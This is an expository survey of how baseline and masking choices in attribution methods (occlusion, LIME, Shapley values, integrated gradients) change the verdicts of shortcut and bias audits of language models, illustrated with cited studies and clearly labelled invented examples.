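# How Baseline and Masking Choices Change the Conclusions of Attribution-Based Audits of Language Models

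## How attribution scores are computed and used in audits

In an attribution-based audit of a language model, the auditor takes one input and one output and computes a score for each input word, called its attribution, that measures how much the word contributed to the output. The auditor then uses these scores to reach a conclusion, called the audit verdict, such as that the model relies on a shortcut or that it treats the name of a religion as a sign of abuse.

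To measure how much a word contributed to a model's output, an audit needs a version of the input in which the word is absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces this to the way people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A language model cannot run on a text with a gap in it, so someone has to choose how to represent absence. The baseline is the reference input, or the reference value of a single word, that represents absence. The removal operator is the rule for making a word count as absent, such as deleting it or replacing it with a special symbol. Every score depends on both choices, although neither is part of the model.

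### Tokens, encoders and decoders

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The language model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which is learned in training. Everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic on these numbers, so an auditor can replace a word's embeddings with zeros, an input that no actual text would produce.

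Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, dates the rise of language models to the centre of the field to the arrival of BERT and GPT, which represent the two model families relevant here. BERT is an encoder. Its developers replaced some of the words in a large body of text with a mask token and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. GPT is a decoder, trained to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Developers usually turn an encoder into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a second, shorter round of training on labelled examples. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that the mask token normally plays no part in fine-tuning. GPT-type decoders generally have no mask token.

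The output under audit is a single number, f(x). For a classifier it is the probability of one class, or the raw score (the logit) from which the model computes that probability. For a decoder it can be the probability of one particular next token. Bastings and colleagues found that switching between probabilities and logits changed the results of integrated gradients, one of the methods below, but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

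### Four ways to compute a score

Below, x_1, …, x_n are the input features (for text, the tokens), b_1, …, b_n are their baseline values, and φ_i is the score of feature i.

**Occlusion** is the simplest method. The auditor replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

φ_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by b_i)

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) defines occlusion with zero as the replacement value, and remarks that setting a feature to zero implicitly chooses a baseline. Occlusion needs only one extra run of the model per word, but it can understate the importance of redundant words. If a film review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing either one leaves the other to support the same prediction, so both can score near zero.

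**LIME** removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, represent the text as a vector z of ones and zeros, one for each word, where one means present and zero means absent. The program draws a large number of such vectors at random, turns each into an altered text h(z), and runs the model on it. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the results, choosing the coefficients that minimise

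Σ π(z) · [f(h(z)) − g(z)]²

where the sum runs over the random samples and the weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. The coefficient of each word is its score, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. The baseline is easy to overlook here because it sits inside h, the step that turns zeros back into text. Bastings and colleagues ran LIME with three versions of that step: a mask token, the token for unknown words, and plain deletion.

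**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's share is the profit that he or she adds, averaged over the possible groups of colleagues already there. The value function v(S) gives the profit when exactly the group S is present, and the share of player i is

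φ_i = Σ p(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with p(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over all groups S that leave out i. The weight p(S) is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i when everyone arrives in random order.

A model does not define v, so the auditor must choose it. The direct choice is to set v(S) to the model's output when the features in S keep their real values and all others take their baseline values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this Baseline Shapley and compares it with two alternatives. One averages over baselines drawn at random from data. The other sets v(S) to the average output over data points that agree with the input on S, so that it reflects what can be inferred about the missing features from the known ones.

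The data-based version of Shapley values and Baseline Shapley can disagree about whether a model uses a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that squares its second feature and ignores its first. At the input (5, 5), its output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. In their data, the first feature equals 5 only when the second does too, so knowing the first reveals the output. The data-based version therefore gives each feature a score of 11.25, while Baseline Shapley gives the ignored feature zero. In a fairness audit, the data-based scores could lead auditors to conclude wrongly that a model uses a feature its developers had kept out of it.

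Shapley values are well regarded largely because of a uniqueness theorem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the popular SHAP method, shows that only one way of dividing the credit has certain desirable properties. But the theorem applies once the value function v is fixed, and it does not determine which v to use. An exact calculation also needs every subset of the features, which Ancona and colleagues consider infeasible beyond 20 to 25 features, so the scores for anything longer than a sentence are estimates.

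**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, does not switch features on and off. It moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

φ_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For text, the calculation gives a score to each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. For text models, the three authors recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. They concede that this is not a valid input, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

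Baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that their scores add up to f(x) − f(b), where x is the input and b is the baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as a typical reference input for sentiment classification, in which case the scores divide up the difference between the model's output for the review and its output for no text. Occlusion scores are not guaranteed to add up to f(x) − f(b). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x_1 · x_2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature one half. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero, so its scores add up to 2 although the output changes by only 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 to the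 first feature and 1 to the second.

### From scores to verdicts

Auditors can use attribution scores to judge whether a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Independent evidence of a shortcut comes from the training data, where "Posting" occurs in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

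Auditors usually judge bias by the scores of identity terms, the words that mark a person's group. Bastings and colleagues list over-reliance on such words among the notorious failures of classifiers that detect toxic comments. An auditor might compute the score of "Muslim" for the toxic class in a harmless sentence like "my neighbour is Muslim". If the score is high, and a comparable word for another group scores low in its place, the auditor concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

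In the third kind of verdict, the auditor judges the explanation itself. Bastings and colleagues show a film review for which the same BERT model's token "eastwood" receives the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from LIME and another gradient method, and a middling score from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects the model of attaching a sentiment to particular names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method. The auditor then has to ask which explanation is faithful, meaning which one reflects what the model used.

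The usual yardsticks come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let f(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full text, and let r be the set of top-scored tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose the model is 90% confident in its answer. Removing the top-scored tokens lowers its confidence to 30%, and keeping only those tokens lowers it to 85%. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Both scores are good, since a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score means that the tokens suffice. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the top-scored tokens.

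DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on a single cut-off. They also include a random ordering for reference, which matters because its score is not zero. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and the random ordering 0.058. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, LIME had 0.437 and the random ordering 0.081.

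The formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness both need altered inputs, just as the scores do. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) expresses both with a function called Replace, which puts something uninformative where the removed tokens were. Sufficiency is f(x) − f(Replace(x, e)), where e marks the tokens to keep. Comprehensiveness has the same form, but e marks the tokens left after the top ones are removed. If an auditor computes scores with one removal operator and grades them with another, the grade depends on both choices.

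### The linear case

Some disagreements about baselines come from the complexity of neural networks, but the choice of baseline can reverse an audit's conclusion even when the model is a simple weighted sum, f(x) = w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n.

Occlusion replaces x_i with its baseline b_i. In a linear model, this leaves every other term unchanged, so the output changes by w_i(x_i − b_i). For Shapley values, adding feature i to any group S changes v by that same amount, and the weights p(S) add up to 1, so the average is also w_i(x_i − b_i). For integrated gradients, the slope in direction i is w_i at every point of the path, so the integral is w_i, and multiplying by (x_i − b_i) gives the same result. LIME gives this result too if its formula includes a constant term and has no cap on the number of words, because the altered outputs then lie exactly on a linear formula. Ancona and colleagues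 state that the first three methods are equivalent for a baseline of zero. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), is the same expression with the feature's average as its baseline.

Now take w = (2, 1) and x = (3, 5). These values could describe a program that ranks customer complaints by urgency, with two points for every "refund" and one for every exclamation mark, and a message that contains "refund" three times and five exclamation marks. The output is 11. Against a baseline of (0, 0), a message with neither, the scores are (6, 5), so "refund" has the higher score. Against a baseline of (2, 0), which might be the typical complaint, the scores are (2, 5), so the exclamation marks have the higher score. An auditor looking for shortcuts would clear the program using the first baseline and report it using the second.

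One result explains why this message outranks one with neither feature, and the other explains why it outranks a typical complaint. The difference doesn't come from out-of-distribution inputs or from disagreement between methods. Messages with zero, two or three refunds can all be ordinary, the program counts them all the same way, and all the methods give identical scores.

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the coding of gender changes what a bias audit finds. A linear model makes a prediction from height, weight and gender, and an auditor uses an all-zeros baseline to explain the prediction for a man. If the data code male as 0, the man's gender equals the baseline and its score is zero, so being male appears to make no difference. If the data code male as 1, the score is −10, so being male appears to lower the prediction. The model and the man are the same in both cases, but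 the baseline is female only under the second coding. Only that calculation compares a man with a woman, which is presumably the purpose of a bias audit.

### A changed question or a removal artefact

A baseline can therefore legitimately change a verdict by changing the question. Auditors can address this by stating the comparison and checking that it is the one the audit needs. Better training would not make the scores (6, 5) and (2, 5) agree, and they don't need to, because they come from different comparisons.

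A score may also include a removal artefact, the part caused by the model's reaction to a strange input rather than by the loss of the word's information. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being positive, and the probability falls to 45% when the auditor masks "superb". A model trained to handle gaps would have given 60%, but this one shifts towards "negative" whenever a mask token appears. Then 0.30 of the 0.45 score reflects the lost word and 0.15 reflects the mask. Masking "the" would also lower the probability by 0.15, entirely because of the mask.

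If the shift is the same for every word, as in this example, the ranking stays the same, but an auditor who flags every word with a score above 0.10 will flag "the". If the shift varies with the position of the gap or the words around it, the ranking can change too. Restating the question as one about mask tokens does not help, because the audit is not meant to measure how the classifier responds to them.

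The 60% is not available in a real audit because it comes from a model with different training. Hase and colleagues therefore hold that, for the existing model, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the drop. They see a problem in how readers interpret the score, since readers assume it reflects what the model learned from its data when part of it does not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already conceded that they could not think of an empirical test that would separate the effects of unnatural inputs from those of a misbehaving model or attribution method. They were less worried about linear models, where removing a feature cannot cause strange interactions.

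One baseline can have both problems, and fixing the first may cause the second. In the gender example, Chen and colleagues show that using the average of the data as the baseline makes the score independent of how gender is coded. The baseline person is then half male and half female, a value that never occurs in the data. This is harmless for a weighted sum, but a neural network has not been trained on such a person, so its output could be almost anything.

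## Ways of removing a word and the question each one asks

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "Spielberg's new film is long" a 0.80 probability of being positive. To test whether the classifier relies on the director's name, an auditor removes the name in four ways and counts any drop in that probability above 0.10 as reliance.

| What happens to "Spielberg's" | Probability of positive | Score | Reliance on the name? |
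|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.76 | 0.04 | No |
| Replaced by a mask token | 0.55 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Replaced by a padding token | 0.68 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Replaced by "Johnson's" | 0.78 | 0.02 | No |

The classifier and sentence are the same in every row. The verdicts differ only because the auditor compared the sentence with four different inputs. To choose among the verdicts, the auditor has to know what the model received each time and what the resulting score measures.

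*Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. It counts a feature as removed only if the model's output no longer depends on what that feature was. Blurring part of a photograph doesn't meet this condition because large shapes such as mountains remain visible. Most removal operators for text do meet it, but they differ in what they leave in place of the removed text.

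### Deletion

Deletion drops the word's tokens from the sequence, so the model receives "new film is long". The score measures how the output would have differed if the writer had left the word out. Somebody could type the shorter text, so the invented score of 0.04 is a sensible measure of that difference.

Few words can be deleted without damaging the sentence. Deleting "film" from "Spielberg's new film is long" leaves "Spielberg's new is long", so the score for "film" includes the effect of the broken grammar on the model's output. Deletion also moves the remaining words. BERT adds numbers to each token's embedding to mark its position, so after a deletion every later word gets the numbers for an earlier position. In a decoder, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so a deletion can affect only the tokens after the gap.

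In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) reject deletion because it alters the syntax and the pattern of attention. Their method for reducing bias in decoders runs each prompt twice, once as written and once without its sensitive words, and they want the two runs to line up token by token.

Deletion damages a prompt less when the unit removed is larger than a word. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe additions to Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. In one demonstration, they scored four sample reviews that came before the review a model had to classify, using the prompt without samples as the baseline. The review to classify was clearly positive, yet all four samples had negative scores for the answer "Positive", and the lowest, −0.28, belonged to a positive sample. Broken grammar cannot explain that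 result, because the prompt without samples is an ordinary prompt.

### Mask tokens, padding tokens and zero vectors

A mask token keeps the word's place. In BERT's original training, it marked a word the model had to guess, so at best the score measures how much the output depends on which word stands there, given that some word does. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) recommends the mask token as a baseline because it is trained to replace random words, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to every word. Fine-tuning without mask tokens does nothing to preserve this property, so some or all of the invented score of 0.25 may be a removal artefact.

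A decoder without a mask token processes "[MASK]" as ordinary text. Fayyazi and colleagues use a neutral placeholder that the tokenizer keeps as a single token. They replace a three-token name with three placeholders, so that every other word keeps its position. The number of placeholders still reveals the length of the name, which strictly violates the condition in *Explaining by Removing* if the unit is a whole name. Subtracting the logits of the masked run from those of the original run gives an occlusion score for every possible next token at once.

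Programs add padding tokens to shorter texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length, and they normally set the model to ignore these tokens. If an auditor replaces "Spielberg's" with a padding token and the model does not ignore it, the model receives an embedding that it has had little or no training in using. The score then measures the effect of exchanging the name for a symbol with no settled meaning, which is unlikely to be useful in an audit. If the program does set the model to ignore the token, the replacement amounts to attention masking, described below.

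Enguehard prefers the mask token to padding as the baseline for integrated gradients, and so do Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, but their reasons conflict. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to be close to a real word's. Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training has changed it, so that it is no longer neutral. Either could be true of a given model, and an auditor can look up which words have embeddings nearest to the padding embedding.

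Sinha Roy and Kundu support their preference with the model's output for inputs that consist entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens:

| Maximum length in tokens | Output, all padding | Output, all mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

They want this output to be near zero, a requirement they attribute to the inventors of integrated gradients. By completeness, the scores then add up to almost all of the model's output for the real text. For example, if the output for a 100-token review were 3.00 (an invented figure), the scores would add up to 2.93 against the all-mask baseline but only 1.88 against the all-padding baseline, leaving 1.12 not attributed to any word.

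The table is weak support for masking single words, and it comes from a period when researchers tested these methods mainly on small encoders such as BERT. The two baselines hardly differ at a length of one token. The longer inputs in the table contain no real words, whereas occlusion replaces one word and keeps the rest. An output near zero is also not necessarily neutral. Some of the values are above 1, so they are not probabilities. If they are logits, a classifier could have a logit of 0 for "positive" and 3 for "negative", which would make it about 95% confident that the empty text is negative.

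For models without a mask token, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or an embedding of zeros. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) masks a word by multiplying its embedding by a number from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 0 has the same effect as a mask token whose embedding is all zeros, without adding a token to the vocabulary. Multiplying by a number such as 0.25 removes the word only partly, which a mask token cannot do. This lets a program adjust the amount of removal gradually during training.

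The effect of replacing a word's embedding with zeros depends on where the auditor inserts them. In BERT, inserting zeros before the position embeddings are added removes the word but keeps its position, while inserting them afterwards removes both. Many newer decoders use position only when computing attention, so the zeroed token keeps its position. In each case, the score compares the word with the absence of any word signal, a comparison that no text corresponds to. Enguehard also points out that a zero vector may not be meaningless, because it could lie very close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning.

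### Attention masking

In the attention step, a model updates its representation of each token with information from other tokens. Hase and colleagues introduced a removal operator that prevents information from the removed word from reaching any other token. The remaining words keep their positions with no placeholder between them, a situation an auditor cannot produce by editing the text. The score measures how much the rest of the computation used information from that word.

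A BERT classifier usually makes its prediction at a special token at the start of the text, so blocking attention to "Spielberg's" keeps the name from having any effect on the prediction. Decoders already block each token from attending to later ones, so the auditor only has to block one more. This doesn't work for the last token of the prompt, because the decoder predicts the next token from that position, and blocking other tokens from attending to it doesn't remove its influence.

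Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for encoders with ordinary training, because these two preserved accuracy best. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and the mask token. Averaging reduces the influence of any one operator, but the result is hard to interpret. In the Spielberg example, the average of the deletion and mask scores is 0.145, which counts as reliance even though deleting the name had little effect.

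### Another word in its place

Replacing "Spielberg's" with "Johnson's" gives an encoder or a decoder a grammatical sentence about a film. This narrows the question to whether the model treats the two names differently. The invented score of 0.02 is good evidence that the classifier doesn't favour Spielberg over someone called Johnson. Because both sentences contain a name, the swap can't show whether the classifier gives a higher probability to every film with a named director.

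Fayyazi and colleagues object to swapping because it introduces a new attribute. If an auditor replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" and the output changes, the model could be reacting to either word. This is a drawback for Fayyazi and colleagues because they want to make the output independent of religion altogether. An auditor testing for unequal treatment, however, may want to measure the contrast between the two groups.

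Miglani and colleagues advise auditors to choose baselines that fit the context and stay within the natural distribution of the data. Their example is a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, whose hobbies the model has to list. The auditor replaces Dave with Sarah, Palm Coast with Seattle, Florida with Washington, lawyer with doctor and "his" with "her". Replacing one city with another keeps the sentence coherent and measures what the original city contributes. Replacing only the token "Palm" would produce a place that is not a city in Florida. They warn that deleting single tokens or replacing them with padding can take the input outside the natural distribution, where the model's outputs may not be accurate.

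Good counterparts can still clash with the words around them. Changing only the city can produce "Seattle, FL", and changing only the name can pair "Sarah" with "his". Captum therefore lets the auditor group correlated features, replace them together and compute one score for the group. It also accepts a distribution of counterparts, such as common first names, so that the score does not depend on a single one.

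Miglani and colleagues computed Shapley values for this prompt. "Dave" had a score of 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, and "his" had 0.22 and −0.26. They describe such associations as potentially biased. How well the scores for "Dave" support a conclusion about gender depends on the names used to replace it. If these were women's names, the scores would reflect a difference between men and women, but if they were men's names, the scores would show only that the model associates Dave with golf more than it does names such as Mike. Requiring replacements to fit the context rules out many bad baselines, but the auditor still has to choose which names to use.

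### Sampling replacements independently or in context

Averaging over many replacements makes the score less dependent on a single choice, but the auditor then has to decide how to draw them. Independent sampling ignores the words that remain:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′)]

Here x_S stands for the words the auditor keeps and X′ for random replacements for the others. For sequences, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, draw the replacements in three ways: each from the overall frequencies in the corpus, each from the frequencies at its position in the sentence, or all jointly from the training corpus. In the Spielberg example, the model might receive "The new film is long" but also "Of new film is long". The score measures the effect of the name relative to that of a typical word.

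Conditional sampling draws only replacements that fit the words that remain:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

For real text, a second language model has to supply the replacements. Hase and colleagues use BERT and weight the classifier's output for each completed text by the probability BERT gives to that completion. With "Spielberg's" replaced, the classifier receives "The new film is long" or "His new film is long". An encoder can fill a gap using the words on both sides, but a decoder used in the ordinary way has only the words before the gap, so it has no context for replacing "Spielberg's", which is the first word.

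A conditional score measures what the word adds to what the rest of the text already reveals. This can hide reliance on a predictable word. Suppose the sentence starts with "Steven Spielberg's", and the classifier gives it 0.80 but gives 0.60 with any other surname. If BERT puts "Spielberg's" back nine times out of ten, the average output after removal is 0.78. The score is only 0.02, although changing the surname lowers the output by 0.20. (These numbers are also invented.)

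Sarpong and Commey note that independent and conditional sampling agree only when the features are independent. Words in a sentence depend on one another, so the choice between the two always matters for text. Researchers have debated it mostly using tables of personal data, with features such as age and marital status.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling but, because this was hard to compute, approximated it with independent sampling. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues on causal grounds that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. An audit investigates how a program's output depends on its inputs. Within the program, the inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the things they represent in the outside world. To measure the effect of an input, one should therefore set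 it to a value and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. Observing a value also gives evidence about the other inputs, so a conditional average mixes the effect of one input with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

Their simplest example resembles the one from Sundararajan and Najmi. A model outputs x_1 and ignores x_2, but the two features are always equal. Conditional sampling therefore gives both features the same score, while independent sampling gives x_2 a score of zero. Similarly, if "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occurred together, a classifier that used only the surname could appear, under conditional sampling, to rely just as much on the first name.

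Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which independent sampling came closer to each feature's true contribution. These experiments add little because they define the true contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly what independent sampling produces for a linear model.

**The in-distribution argument.** Independent sampling can combine values that never occur together. In census data, for example, it can produce a husband who has never married (*Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2019). Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the model was not trained on such inputs, so the scores are computed from uncontrolled outputs.

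They tested this on artificial data where the correct explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features, all of them noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features showed the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Independent sampling failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling had a far lower error rate. Independent sampling had mixed values from different points, which created new outliers that the detector reacted to.

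Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The resulting network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Under independent sampling, the average score for sex over the data fell to zero. Under conditional sampling, the two networks had similar scores. If the original network treated men and women differently, the second presumably still does for nearly everyone, but an auditor using independent sampling would clear it.

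A defender of independent sampling can reply that zero is the right answer. If the other features together reveal a person's sex, a network can ignore the sex entry and make the same predictions from those features. Whether such a network relies on sex depends on what the auditor means by relying. An auditor who wants to know whether the network uses the entry for sex needs independent sampling. Conditional sampling suits an auditor who wants to know whether information about sex affects the decisions by any route, though a high score doesn't show which route. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly concludes, from two applications on real data, that neither kind of sampling is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data.

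This settles much of the dispute, but independent sampling can fail even at describing the model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) recounts how Slack and colleagues took models that decide solely by a sensitive feature, such as race, and changed their behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The scores for the sensitive feature vanished, although the models still decided by that feature alone on realistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how explanations could mislead in this way without an attacker. If an image classifier tends to label any picture with many black pixels as a dog, and the auditor removes pixels by blackening them, the explanation for a picture of a dog may largely reflect that tendency.

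*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which also sets features by intervention but then lets the other features change as they would in the real world. This requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. Such a model is at least conceivable for age and income, but it is unclear what it would be for the words of a sentence.

### Specifying the question for generative models

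With a classifier, the auditor has one prediction to explain. A decoder generates its answer token by token, using each token as input for the next, so the auditor has to decide which part of the answer to explain and which tokens can receive credit for it. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) proposes that every audit state five things: the score it explains (such as a logit or a probability), what it holds fixed, the target output, the process of generation, and the features eligible for attribution.

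In Nguyen's example, a model translating "The dog is black" into French has written "Le chien est". If all the tokens so far can receive credit for the next word, "noir", most of it goes to the French words, because they help to predict what comes next. If the auditor holds the French words fixed and lets only the prompt receive credit, it goes mainly to "black". Both results are correct. The mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, is to conclude from the first result that the prompt did not matter. A developer investigating a false statement in a summary could make this mistake and wrongly rule out the source document as the cause.

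To measure the effect, Nguyen applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline to the decoder OLMoE as it answered 120 general-knowledge questions. When all tokens could receive attribution, the model's own earlier words received 29%, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the tokens that mark the structure of the chat 36%. Holding the model's words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, and only slightly more than half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

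The choice of score mattered about as much. Nguyen explained the same answer token using its logit, its probability and its log probability as the score, and the rank correlations between the resulting orderings were between 0.47 and 0.62. The probability and its logarithm gave different orderings even though they always rise together, because integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path and the logarithm changes how much each part of the path counts. Captum uses the log probability if the auditor supplies the text to explain, and by default it explains the model's most likely continuation.

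The auditor can also hold fixed a process inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves the embeddings from zero to their real values, the router may switch to different sub-networks, making the output jump in a way that the slopes do not capture. In a test on 60 questions with 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices to those for the real input, the gap fell to 17%. So the path from a zero baseline can change which parts of the model run, as well as feed the model a strange input.

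The contract has no separate entry for the baseline or the removal operator. Nguyen holds tokens fixed by giving them their real embeddings in the baseline, and sets the other embeddings to zero. The auditor of "Spielberg's new film is long" could fill in all five entries, with the name as the eligible feature and the probability of "positive" as the score, and still get two verdicts of "yes" and two of "no". To avoid this, the auditor would have to add a sixth entry for what replaces the name.

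## Why altered inputs fall outside the training data and what that does to scores

A sentence with a gap, a run of mask tokens or an all-zero embedding is usually out of distribution. It is unlike the model's training data, so training did not determine how the model responds to it. Some recent work on decoders uses very unusual inputs. *DMDIntel* (2026) overwrites the most influential tokens with whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) replaces words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS". *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead leaves the text intact and blocks attention to the chosen tokens.

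Attribution methods remove different amounts of text. Occlusion removes one word at a time, so a 100-word review keeps 99 of its words. LIME and Shapley values remove about half the words on average. To compute sufficiency, Hase and colleagues keep between 5% and 50% of the tokens and remove the rest. An argument that justifies masking one word may therefore fail for LIME, Shapley values and sufficiency.

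### Lost information or a strange input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues raised this problem for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Researchers commonly graded attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Accuracy could fall because those pixels carried information, or because the altered picture was unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues argued that separating the two causes requires training a new model on the altered pictures.

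Their main evidence comes from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's accuracy was 76.68% on intact photographs and fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant value. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of each photograph still held most of the information needed, so the unfamiliar input must have caused most of the original classifier's failure.

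Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only retraining exposes a bad ranking.

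The way they generated the data suggests a different conclusion. The features of each data point are

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive, and a is zero for the 12 uninformative features. The random number η is noise that all 16 features share, and it is about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model probably did rely on them, and its accuracy fell because it could no longer cancel the noise. A retrained model can cancel it using the four remaining features alone. Retraining therefore shows which features a new model could do without, while an auditor usually wants to know what the existing model uses.

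Hase and colleagues also object, in general terms, that a retrained model is a different model. They agree with Hooker and colleagues that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem, but think the claim needs a stronger argument.

### The social-misalignment argument

The argument borrows an idea from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They distinguish the causal chain that led to a model's decision from the behaviour that people attribute to the model when they see an explanation. Suppose a program highlights some words in a text to explain its decision. Readers assume that it decided on the basis of those words, but it may have selected them after deciding. Hase and colleagues call an explanation socially misaligned when people expect one kind of information and it gives them another. They argue that attribution scores are misaligned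 in this way:

- People expect a score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence for or against an answer.
- On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on the model's random starting weights, on the random seed that also sets the order of the training examples, and on hyperparameters, the training settings that developers choose.
- Attribution methods compute scores from outputs on such inputs, so the scores partly reflect these accidents of training rather than what the model learned.

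Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify the sentiment of single words. If an auditor replaces the only word with a mask token, nothing else is left, so each word's score is f(word) − f(MASK). Every score therefore depends on the model's output for the mask token, which no training example contained.

In a hypothetical case, two developers train this classifier with different seeds and get models that agree on every word in the dictionary. Both models give "decent" a 0.70 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.85. The score of "decent" is then 0.20 for one model and −0.15 for the other, so the word counts as positive in one audit and negative in the other. The ranking of words is the same in both audits because each subtracts a single number from every word's output. In longer texts, each altered input has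 its own output, so the ranking can change too.

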